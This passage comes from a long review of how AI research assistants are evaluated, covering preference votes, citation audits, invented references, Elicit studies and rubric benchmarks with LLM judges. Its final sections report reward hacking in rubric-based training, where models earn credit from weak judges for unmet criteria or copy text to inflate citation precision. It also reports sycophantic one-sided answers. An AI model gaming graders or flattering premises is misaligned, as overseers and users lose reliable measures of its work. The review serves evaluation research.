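where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a given source. A report on microplastics that cites eight studies once each has a diversity of 3. If it cites the same eight studies twice each, it has 16 citations but its diversity is still 3, and if it cites a single study eight times, its diversity is 0. Voters preferred diversity, which raised the chance of winning by 1.78 points per standard deviation. The drop of 3.55 points applies when diversity stays the same, and in that case the extra citations are largely repeats. A reference to a new study raises both numbers, so this result is compatible with the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found.

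Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions with votes from 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise. These voters also preferred fewer but more diverse citations. They strongly disliked mismatches, such as a numbered citation in the text with no entry in the reference list, and answers lost 10 points for each standard deviation of mismatch. Readers can spot this kind of error without opening a source. The voters also liked long answers, which gained 21 points per standard deviation of length. All the answers came from the same two models, so that figure may partly reflect how those models write. Still, it suggests that experts can also prefer longer answers.

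Developers sometimes replace voters with language models, which have their own biases. None of the four models that Hou and colleagues tested significantly penalised the mismatches, and three favoured longer answers in both datasets.

*OmniScientist* (2025) describes another platform, ScienceArena, where experts vote on anonymous research outputs. The paper singles out citations as what matters in literature reviews and emphasises a balance of novelty and feasibility in research ideas. But this can't settle the disagreement, because voters may care about the number, range or accuracy of citations. These had different effects on SciArena, where repeated citations even counted against an answer.

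### Why the votes differ

The most important conflict is over citations that don't support the text. They went with more votes from the public and fewer from researchers.

Model generation is an unlikely explanation, because the two platforms collected votes at around the same time in 2025 and their line-ups partly overlapped, with versions of Gemini 2.5 on both. The gap between either platform's models and the search engines of early 2023 is much larger, which is another reason not to extrapolate from the correlation of −0.96.

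Statistical controls explain some of the conflict. In the reanalysis, they changed the effect of citation count from slightly positive to clearly negative for votes from a single platform. The public's apparent liking for irrelevant citations could also shrink or change sign under such controls if it is partly a liking for long answers. The Search Arena votes are public, so anyone could check this by applying Hou and colleagues' model to them. The labels also differ. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, and contradictions alone may account for some of the penalty.

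The task matters too. Both answers on SciArena drew on the same passages, so an extra citation couldn't signal a better search, as it could on Search Arena. The questions also differed. On Search Arena, 22% of the English-language questions were technology comparisons and 11% were about entertainment characters, and someone who wants to know about a new phone may not care whether every link is exact. This would also explain some differences in which sources people preferred. Search Arena users tended to prefer answers that cited social media, blogs and forums, and to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia, partly, it seems, because encyclopedia articles are a poor source for very recent events. When Zhao and colleagues asked four researchers to compare SciArena with commercial tools, the researchers complained about citations to blogs and media articles, which they considered less trustworthy.

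That leaves expertise, which probably has a large effect, at least on the penalty for unsupportive citations. A toxicologist who sees a familiar paper cited for a claim about microplastics may know straight away that the paper is about something else, whereas a member of the public would have to open and understand it. But the SciArena researchers had also been trained and knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, so they may have read more carefully than they would at work. The two studies differed in their voters, questions and search processes, and reanalysis cannot fully separate the effects of these differences. Showing the SciArena pairs to the general public would test the effect of expertise more directly.

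Whose votes a company collects therefore matters a great deal when it builds research assistants. Some of its users are specialists, like the SciArena voters, while others are executives or worried parents, who are more like the Search Arena voters. A combined win rate hides the difference between these groups. If most votes come from people who can't judge the citations, training on those votes could reward a tool for adding loosely relevant references.

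Both answers on SciArena use the same passages from the search, so even specialists can't penalise the omission of a study the search missed by choosing one answer over the other. A voter who knows the study can, however, mark both answers as bad.

### Elicit's test with 17 researchers

A company can pay experts to study whole reports instead of collecting quick votes. Elicit did this for the launch of its automated reports, and later published the method behind its headline figures. It recruited 17 researchers, none of whom was an active user of its product at the time, and they assessed 29 reports from Elicit and 120 from five competing tools.

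The researchers gave each report an overall grade, then rated its five most important claims for accuracy and for support from the citations. Elicit scored 7.3 on overall quality, well ahead of ChatGPT's deep research at 6.1 and Ai2 Scholar QA, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, at 5.4. But the same tools scored 4.3, 4.2 and 4.2 out of 5 on accuracy. Undermind, a competitor, scored highest on support from citations with 4.0, and Elicit scored 3.8.

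So tools that were almost equally accurate on their main claims received very different overall grades. In comments that may partly explain the difference, the researchers praised Elicit for its tables, scholarly sources, clear account of its methods, and exact quotations that made citations easy to check. Some of this is presentation, but much of it helps readers find mistakes, which matters for research even if it doesn't make the report more accurate. A single grade can't separate presentation from help with finding mistakes. It may also reflect accuracy beyond the five chosen claims, where Elicit expects its product to do best.

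The evaluators may have marked support less strictly than it appears. Elicit was surprised that its quotations gave it no advantage in these marks, since most of the other tools cite only whole papers. It suspects that the evaluators accepted a link to a paper as sufficient, as is normal in academic writing. If so, even experts paid to assess citations did not always look for the passage that supported a claim.

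Elicit asked the researchers how many hours each tool would save them in writing a systematic review. The answers ranged from 0 to 960 hours (six months of full-time work). The company reported medians of 16 hours for Elicit, 12 for Undermind and 6 for ChatGPT. The median was a sensible choice because one answer of 960 among 29 would raise the average by 33 hours.

These hours are guesses, like other self-estimated savings, and they vary so widely that the researchers probably had different things in mind. Two people who thought equally well of the report could truthfully answer "months" and "zero" if one would use it in place of most of the review and the other would redo every step to be safe. The median of 16 therefore depends on how much these 17 people would trust a report as well as on how good it was.

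The ranking of the tools is more informative than the number of hours, because a researcher's habits affect all of her estimates, and Elicit compared the tools on the same questions. But Elicit ran the study itself, paid the evaluators, and used the same people for several rounds, during which they saw its reports improve. It acknowledges that the payment and the repeated rounds could have biased the results, but points out that the evaluators justified their ratings and sometimes preferred a competitor. Their comments on each product's links and menus show that the evaluators also knew which tool they were grading, unlike the voters on Search Arena and SciArena.

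## Audits of claims and citations in finished reports

On Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with about as many extra votes as supporting ones, perhaps because few voters opened the links. In an audit, a person or, now more often, a language model splits a finished report into individual statements and checks each one against its sources.

### How an audit works

The auditor splits the report into statements that make one claim each, then fetches the text of every source. The auditor next reads each statement beside each source and decides whether the source supports it, which is the slow part. The table shows the result for an invented report on microplastics with five statements and four sources.

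| Statement | Sources cited | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Microplastics occur in human placentas. | A, C | A, C |
| 2. Women with higher exposure had lighter babies. | A, B | B |
| 3. The link was stronger for boys. | B | C |
| 4. Contamination in the laboratory can inflate exposure figures. | none | D |
| 5. Microplastics cause premature birth. | D | none |

Three of the report's six citations lead to a source that supports the statement, so citation precision is 50%. Citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their citations, is 40% because only the first two of the five statements pass.

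Some auditors instead check whether any source on the report's list supports a statement, even if the report cites that source in the wrong place. Only statement 5 fails that test. One auditor could therefore correctly say that 20% of the statements lack support, and another that 60% do.

### One-sided answers and unsupported statements

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited nine public search and deep research tools on 303 questions. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology had contributed 135 of these. The other 168 were leading questions on disputed subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The researchers presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They based their eight measures on failures that users had pointed out in an earlier study:

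- one-sided answers, which give arguments for only one side of a debate;
- overconfident answers, which are one-sided and also get the top mark for confident tone;
- relevant statements, the share that help to answer the question;
- uncited sources, the share of listed sources that the text never cites;
- unsupported statements, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports;
- source necessity, the share of listed sources that the report needs to support its claims (3/4 in the invented report, because C covers everything that A does);
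- citation accuracy, which is citation precision under another name;
- citation thoroughness, the share of all possible correct citations that the report makes (3/5 in the invented report).

The deep research tools had these results in August 2025:

| Tool | Sources per report | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
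| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

All five tools gave one-sided answers to most of the debate questions. Perplexity's ordinary search did so more than 83% of the time, and more than 90% of its answers sounded very confident. Answers from its deep research mode sounded much less confident but were only somewhat more balanced.

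GPT-5 deep research argued for whichever side the question favored, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues regard as sycophancy. If an executive asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels without knowing that the premise is disputed, they won't learn that from a one-sided answer, though one could object that the question asked for only one side.

The test for one-sidedness is also lenient, because a report needs only one contrary statement to pass. GPT-5 deep research wrote about 142 statements per report, several times as many as most of its competitors, so it had more chances to include one. That may account for part of its lead.

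The figures for unsupported statements are harder to believe. An average Perplexity report had about 30 statements, about seven of them relevant, and about six citations, three or four of them correct. If 97.5% of the relevant statements lacked support, nearly all the correct citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question, which is possible but seems unlikely. The citation accuracy figures are probably safer, since they don't depend on the judge's view of relevance (although the paper's text gives 40.3% for Gemini instead of 50.3%).

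### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 language models as research agents and checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links opened and more than 80% of citations led to a relevant page. Scores on the third check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.4, almost every link worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 48% of the claims.

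The citations failed most often because the linked page did not support the claim. A reader who clicks on a link can see at once whether it opens and roughly what the page is about, but checking whether it supports the claim takes much longer.

Onweller and colleagues call the third score factual accuracy, but it measures whether a claim agrees with the cited page. A true claim therefore fails if its reference doesn't support it, and an agent can pass by accurately copying a false claim from a content farm. If a paragraph has one citation at the end, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, so a single reference can produce several failures. The researchers drew on 130 questions, but each model may have answered only 30, because the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth.

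They also varied the number of tool calls (single actions such as a web search) that two of the models could make. The table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

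Between 2 and 150 calls, the two models' average share of supported claims fell from 79% to 37%, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models attach facts to the wrong sources more easily when they have more material to combine. The figures at 2 calls may depend on very few citations, since 11 supported claims out of 14 would give 78.6% and four out of five would give 80%. But both models also declined between 10 and 150 calls.

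Makers and public voters tend to treat a long list of sources as a sign of rigour, but these results give reason to doubt that it is one. Suppose a report written after a short search makes 20 claims, 79% of them supported, and one written after a long search makes 100 claims, 37% of them supported. The second has 37 supported claims instead of about 16, so the extra searching added information. But it also has 63 unsupported claims instead of about four, and they look just like the supported ones.

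More citations don't always mean less accurate ones, though. In the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 deep research had both the most citations per statement and the highest citation accuracy. Across the five tools, accuracy had no clear relationship with the number of sources. The number of sources is therefore a poor guide to how well they support a report's claims, and a company that wants to know has to check a sample of the claims.

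### Invented references

Some citations link to pages that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents had cited in answers to 100 research questions. When an address didn't work, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classified the address as stale if they found one and invented if they didn't.

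Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the web addresses were dead, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. The researchers describe these rates as lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. However, a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented, which raises the estimate of invented addresses.

The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied almost three quarters of the deep research addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models. The higher combined rate therefore comes from Google's agent and doesn't show that deep research in general produces more invented references. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent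 may cite only pages it has visited, though they can't confirm this from outside.

Dead web addresses are fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave three newer models a small program that checks whether an address works, and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged.

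A company could easily mistake fixing dead links for improving the support for claims. A model can pass the link check by replacing a dead link with any working page on the topic, which leaves the claim no better supported than before. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all links already worked, but about half of the claims lacked support.

### How often automated checkers are wrong

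Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 to make about 80,000 decisions on whether a source supported a statement. For comparison, two people judged 100 pairs of statements and sources, and the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones was 0.62. If half of the model's labels and half of the human labels were "supported", that correlation would mean they agreed on (1 + 0.62)/2, or 81%, of the pairs.

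Other checkers have had similar problems. On AttributionBench, a collection of citations with human labels, even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only 80% on macro-F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Onweller and colleagues, who cite this result, calibrated their own judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but don't give its error rate.

Such errors distort the published percentages. If a checker is wrong about a share e of both good and bad citations, a tool with true precision p will appear to have

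measured precision = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

With e = 0.19, a tool with a true precision of 90% would score 75%, and one with 20% would score 31%. The errors pull every score towards 50%, so the real differences between tools would be larger than the measured ones.

However, the judge used by Onweller and colleagues may wrongly reject citations more often than it wrongly accepts them. If it accepted 19% of bad citations, no model could score below 19%, but GPT-5.4 scored 16.7% with 150 tool calls. A judge that makes many mistakes but seldom accepts a bad citation must mostly be rejecting good ones, perhaps because the supporting passage is deep inside a long page. In that case, the published scores are too low.

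A judge model may also give higher scores to models from its own family. GPT-5 was the judge when GPT-5 deep research scored highest. But GPT-5's ordinary web search had a citation accuracy of 31.4%, lower than any of the deep research tools, so this bias can't fully explain the result.

### Elicit compared with human reviewers

Audits of finished reports start from the sources a tool chose. To find out what it missed, researchers need a list of what it should have found, and a thorough systematic review provides one. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder (2025, *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*) put the questions from four such reviews to Elicit. The reviews covered vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction.

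After searching and screening, Elicit was left with an average of 39.5% of the relevant studies, ranging from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment. The reviews' own searches, one of which covered 15 databases, had found 94.5%. These percentages are based on all the relevant studies that either method found, so they exclude any that both missed.

Elicit's final lists lacked 125 of the studies in the original reviews. It had retrieved and then rejected 34 of them, including one that met every criterion but scored 4.8, when inclusion required a score above 4.8. The other 91 were not among the 500 papers that Elicit retrieved for each question. Of these, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the database it was searching, so the main problem was how it ranked papers. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the reviewers had overlooked, which makes it a useful addition to a conventional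 search.

Elicit claims 95% search recall based on its own test of a newer version, which adds keyword search to semantic search. Repeating Lau and Golder's comparison with that version would show how much of the gap the new search has closed.

Tools can also make mistakes when extracting data from papers. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues checked Elicit's answers against seven published reviews in the life and environmental sciences. For each kind of fact, such as the study species or whether the paper declared conflicts of interest, they wrote an instruction for Elicit and revised it up to five times to get the right answer for at least seven of eight papers. They succeeded for 70 of 90 kinds. When they tried those 70 instructions on eight new papers per review, only 48 still met the standard, and overall accuracy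 was about 87%.

Some decline was likely, because the researchers had kept the instructions that did best on a small sample. An instruction that gets 80% of papers right will still get at least seven out of eight right about half the time. Any user who tests an instruction on a few familiar papers faces the same problem.

Two people had independently extracted some of the facts. They disagreed with each other on 1.9% of the values, while Elicit disagreed with the human answers on 10.6%. Some of Elicit's mistakes were errors of interpretation. For example, it often treated a mention of ethics approval as proof that the researchers had registered their study plan in advance.

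Lagisz and colleagues then repeated the extraction from a second account, with the same papers and instructions. Elicit returned the same value 89% of the time, but the same stated reason only 29% of the time and the same supporting quotation 37% of the time (200 of 536 cases, though the paper's abstract gives 46%). After Elicit switched all users to a "high accuracy" mode in May 2025, a third run matched the first on 77% of the values, 10% of the quotations and none of the reasons. Accuracy in that run was 82%, slightly lower than before, though the difference could be due to chance.

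Users can't be sure that Elicit's explanation describes how the tool reached its answer, even though two differently worded reasons can express the same thought and two quotations can support the same value equally well.

Human reviewers don't always do much better than AI tools. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) reports that Elicit was 81.4% accurate and human reviewers 86.7% accurate across 602 data points in a review of psychological factors in skin conditions. The difference was not statistically significant. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that Elicit extracted more than the human reviewer in 29% of cases, the same in 21%, and data that matched only partly or deviated in the remaining half.

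The same performance can look good or bad depending on whether errors are counted by study or by data field. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a review, compared Elicit's extractions with the reviewers' own and found discrepancies in 3 of 15 studies. These discrepancies affected 20% of the studies but only about 0.9% of the individual data fields. Even at the lower rate, one wrong number can change what a reader concludes from a study.

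### What a perfect score leaves out

Suppose all the claims and citations in the invented microplastics report were corrected, so that precision and recall both reached 100%. The report could still omit a study that found no link with birth weight and was ten times larger than the others. It could also present two papers about the same women as independent confirmation. An audit of the report's sentences would find neither problem, because no sentence mentions the missing study and each of the two papers does support the claim.

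A report that weighs evidence badly can pass an audit in the same way. The sentence "Some studies found lighter babies and others did not" may be true and well cited, yet leave out that every study that found lighter babies was small and poorly controlled.

Omissions are common. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested how well language models extract data from randomised trials. The extracted data was mostly correct, but the models left out key information. If a search finds 40% of the relevant studies, as Elicit's did in early 2025, a report can describe all of those studies accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.

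Optimising for audit scores could make this worse, because precision and recall measure only what a report contains. In the original version of the invented report, deleting the uncited warning about laboratory contamination would raise citation recall from 40% to 50%. Training a tool on that score would reward it for leaving out caveats that are hard to source and difficult claims that might fail the check.

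To detect omissions, an auditor needs an external standard, such as a systematic review or an expert's list of what a good answer must include. Systematic reviews exist only for questions that researchers have already studied thoroughly, and a user with one of those questions could read the review instead of the report.

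## Whether rubrics and automated judges track expert judgement

Many benchmarks for research reports have a rubric for each question, which is a weighted list of criteria. An expert on microplastics, for example, can list what a good report on the subject must contain, so a marker can check for omissions as well as errors. Research tools answer the questions, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) decides which criteria each report meets. A formula turns these verdicts into a score.

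### How a rubric produces a score

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 questions with 2,593 criteria. For each question, one person drafted the criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, and negative weights penalise faults. One question is whether social media has done society more good or harm. The table shows how one report did on three of the criteria.

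| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points with partial credit | Points without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society | +5 | met | +5 | +5 |
| Mentions laws or policies in at least one area | +3 | not met | 0 | 0 |
| Makes blanket statements, especially about mental health, without citations | −4 | partly met | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 5 |

The final score is

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

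where a verdict is 1 for "met", 0.5 for "partly met" and 0 for "not met". If the rubric had only these three criteria, the report would score 3/8, or 37.5%. Without partial credit, "partly met" counts as "not met", so the uncited statements cost nothing and the score rises to 62.5%. On the full benchmark the effect went the other way, because half-met requirements also stopped earning points. Gemini's deep research tool, which came first, fell from 67.7% to 61.5%.

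The weights also determine how far one quality can make up for the lack of another. A report that named five areas and made uncited blanket statements throughout would still gain a point.

A rubric can only catch omissions its writers know about. Sharma and colleagues defined an expert as someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is good at designing tasks. They let contributors choose familiar subjects but did not require specialists. A generalist's rubric for the microplastics question might well leave out the same important study that the report left out.

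Nine people also marked reports by hand to test the judges. Without partial credit, the judges' agreement with them was 0.72 to 0.76 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. With partial credit, it fell to between 0.53 and 0.57, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity. But part of the drop comes from having three possible verdicts instead of two, since random guessing scores about 0.33 with three balanced verdicts and about 0.5 with two.

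The wording of the criteria mattered more. Adding short examples improved agreement slightly, but when a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifications and examples, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than chance.

### A benchmark from the maker of a competing tool

DRACO, the benchmark from Perplexity and Harvard, uses 100 tasks that started as real requests to Perplexity's deep research tool. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, drafted the rubrics with help from a language model. A task has about 39 criteria on average, and half of them concern factual accuracy. The penalties can be much harsher than in ResearchRubrics. A report earns at most 20 points for a correct fact but can lose 500 for dangerous medical advice, enough to reduce its score to zero.

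Perplexity's tool came first with 70.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with web search (59.8%) and Gemini Deep Research (59.0%). Perplexity's role in creating the benchmark could have affected this result in either direction. The company drew the tasks from requests that had left its users dissatisfied, and it sent back about 45% of them for revision because its own tool scored above 90%. Both choices made the benchmark harder for Perplexity in particular. But the company also rewrote the requests to add the kind of context that went with successful results on its own product, and it wrote the prompts for the Claude models in the comparison. DRACO is public, so another group could rerun it with different prompts.

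Scores varied widely with the choice of judge. Perplexity's best version scored 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. Zhong and colleagues point out that the ranking was stable, and the top four systems did keep their order, but the gaps between them changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was 7.4 points behind Perplexity's second-best version with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, and only 0.2 points behind with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

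### Testing the benchmark against experts

Meta-evaluation means testing a benchmark. Researchers usually do this by showing experts pairs of reports and checking whether the benchmark gives a higher score to the one the experts prefer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined how well this method works by applying it to ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from their own institute, the Allen Institute for AI, with 200 computer science questions from real users.

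A report's score on ScholarQA-CS2 is the average of four metrics: answer recall (the share of necessary points it covers), answer relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), citation precision and citation recall. Language models write the list of necessary points and score the report on all four metrics.

Five experts with graduate degrees ranked reports from six tools in sets of three, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. This produced 600 pairs, each judged by two experts. The two agreed on only 55.0% of pairs, counting cases where one declared a tie and the other picked a winner as disagreements. Hwang and colleagues write that giving these cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right, because even half credit for every remaining pair would raise it to only 77.5%. If they actually gave full credit, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17%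 of pairs.

The benchmark agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as they agreed with each other. To compare rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

These correlations use a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties. For whole tools, tau was 0.40, which means the benchmark and the experts ordered about 70% of tool pairs the same way. For individual reports, it was only 0.25. Averaging over many questions cancels much of the noise in single votes, so votes are better suited to ranking tools than to checking the score of one report.

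Even the agreement on tool rankings depended heavily on whether Elicit was included. Without it, tau rose to 0.70. The experts tended to rank Elicit's reports lower than the benchmark did, perhaps because the researchers had put all reports into the same format. In Elicit's own test, evaluators had praised its tables and exact quotations, which a uniform format could make less useful.

Votes are a poor way to validate a single metric because a voter judges the whole report. Suppose one report on microplastics covers more of the literature and the other has better citations. An expert who votes for the second appears to contradict the answer recall metric, even if the first report's higher score for coverage is correct. Hwang and colleagues therefore also asked experts to rate coverage, relevance and citations separately. "Near-experts" assessed reports on 20 existing questions in or near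 their fields, and "deep experts" wrote 25 questions on topics they knew very well and assessed the reports on them.

| Metric | Near-experts: overall votes | Near-experts: separate ratings | Deep experts: overall votes | Deep experts: separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
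| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The table shows how often each metric matched the experts' judgements. Answer recall looks no better than guessing when compared with the overall votes, since a random choice between two winners and a tie would be right about a third of the time. It does much better when compared with ratings of coverage. The citation figures understate agreement because the experts and the judge often checked different claims. When both checked the same claims, agreement rose to 75% for citation precision and 69% for citation recall, with the judge usually more lenient than the experts.

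The overall score agreed with near-experts' votes on 65.0% of 60 pairs and with deep experts' votes on 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues infer that an LLM judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for a specialist. This is plausible, and it would matter when only a specialist would notice an omission. But with so few pairs, the eight-point gap could easily be chance.

The experts also valued different things in a report. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings for relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims, so no single score can match both.

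Agreement also depends on which tools are compared. It was substantially higher when the researchers kept only three tools of clearly different quality. Benchmark makers can therefore get a higher validation figure by comparing a good tool, a mediocre one and a bad one.

### Predicting what users want

Most of these experts assessed answers to other people's questions, but Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, studied researchers who had asked their own. They built MyScholarQA, a deep research tool that infers a profile of the user's interests from papers the user selects. It then proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics, and writes a report that follows the approved ones.

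In an offline test with simulated users and an LLM judge, MyScholarQA beat all its competitors on three of five measures of report quality. The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each as they used the tool. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its outputs, which included statements in profiles, proposed actions and how the tool carried out those actions in its reports.

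The other 27% revealed nine common flaws that the offline metrics had missed:

- in profiles, the wrong technical terms for the user's field, claims that applied to only some of the user's papers, statements true of almost anyone in the field, and false contrasts ("you are X, not Y");
- in proposed actions, too narrow a focus, or a drift away from the question;
- in reports, vague content, an unsuitable format, or failure to follow part of an approved action.

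The researchers next tested whether LLM judges could have predicted these complaints. For each output that a user disliked, they added two that the same user liked, one of them as similar in style as possible to the disliked one. Always guessing "liked" would therefore be right 67% of the time, and none of the four judges did significantly better than that.

That is a poor result, but the judges may still have learned something. A judge that caught half of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged a quarter of the liked ones would also be right 67% of the time. Half of the outputs it flagged would be disliked ones, compared with a third of all outputs. Balepur and colleagues add that models trained on more user data might do better than the off-the-shelf judges they tested.

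A judge that fails to predict user satisfaction may still measure research value. For example, a user may dislike an accurate report because it has no bullet points, and a judge that misses this could still be good at checking facts. A judge that predicted satisfaction perfectly would rate a report highly even when the user had overlooked its errors or omissions. Some participants overlooked a possible failure of this kind in MyScholarQA. When it highlighted nothing for an action they had requested, they assumed that no such content existed, although the tool may have been at fault. Researchers could test whether judges measure research value only by giving them reports with errors and omissions that specialists had already identified.

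Some of the complaints are relevant to research value. If a report is written for someone more expert than the user, she may not understand it, and vague content gives her little to reason with.

Several of the same researchers then studied proposed actions on a larger scale in *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), recording 8,103 decisions by 19 computer science researchers to accept or reject an action. Users were more often satisfied with how the tool carried out an action than with the suggestion itself. They accepted about 80% of proposals to summarise key points but only 49% of those to make connections with other fields. The most common reason for rejecting an action was that it narrowed the question too much.

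GPT-5 predicted these choices with a macro-F1 of 0.61 when it saw examples from all users and 0.68 when it saw the same user's past choices. Random guessing scored 0.50. Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for some of their old questions. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.67, about the same as GPT-5's on those questions. One user first wanted a definition of fall detection because it suited the intended audience, but later rejected it because they already knew what a fall is. Such changes limit how well any judge can predict what users want, unless the tool asks them.

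The researchers warn that optimising for the actions people select could reinforce confirmation bias, or produce reports that users find helpful but that don't improve their results. A worried parent might never select a search for studies that contradict her fears, even if it would improve the report more than a summary would.

### When the rubric becomes the target

Rubrics also let developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended questions, with the judge's score as the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes that score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A constant bias does no harm, because it raises every answer's score equally. But if the judge scores long or self-assured answers higher, training can raise the score by increasing the bias.

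Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the improvement from rubric-based training is real. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three models judged unmet.

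With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end of training, most of the new credit was for criteria that, according to the panel, the answers did not meet. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, which is respectable for an automated checker. A judge accurate enough to compare finished products may still be too weak to train against, because training favours answers the judge wrongly accepts. The model trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

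The judges made three types of mistake about equally often: they accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. Suppose a criterion requires a report to say that laboratory contamination can inflate microplastics measurements and to explain how researchers control for it. A judge might give full credit to a report that only mentions contamination. The stronger judge made about one seventh as many mistakes, in similar proportions across the three types.

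Even a perfect judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After training with the stronger judge, language models rated the trained model above the original when they marked answers against the rubric, but below it when they judged overall quality without one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. All the criteria had positive weights, so an extra claim could earn points and a false one lost none unless it caused the answer to fail a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that such rubrics encourage longer answers with more claims, though their evidence is only correlational. Because the comparison relied on language models, it doesn't show that human experts would prefer the original.

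Changing a rubric during training is one way to make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this by leaving out a random selection of criteria at every training step, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training begins.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) adds new criteria during training instead. Training of its deep research model, which has 8 billion parameters, began with criteria that a language model had written after searching the web. During training, the language model compares several answers to the same question and writes new criteria for their strengths and faults. The system keeps the criteria that best separate the answers. Some of the new criteria penalise tricks, such as copying retrieved text word for word to increase citation precision. Similar copying had increased Bing Chat's citation precision in 2023.

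The researchers also ran shorter experiments with fixed rubrics. The table shows scores on four benchmarks before and after this training.

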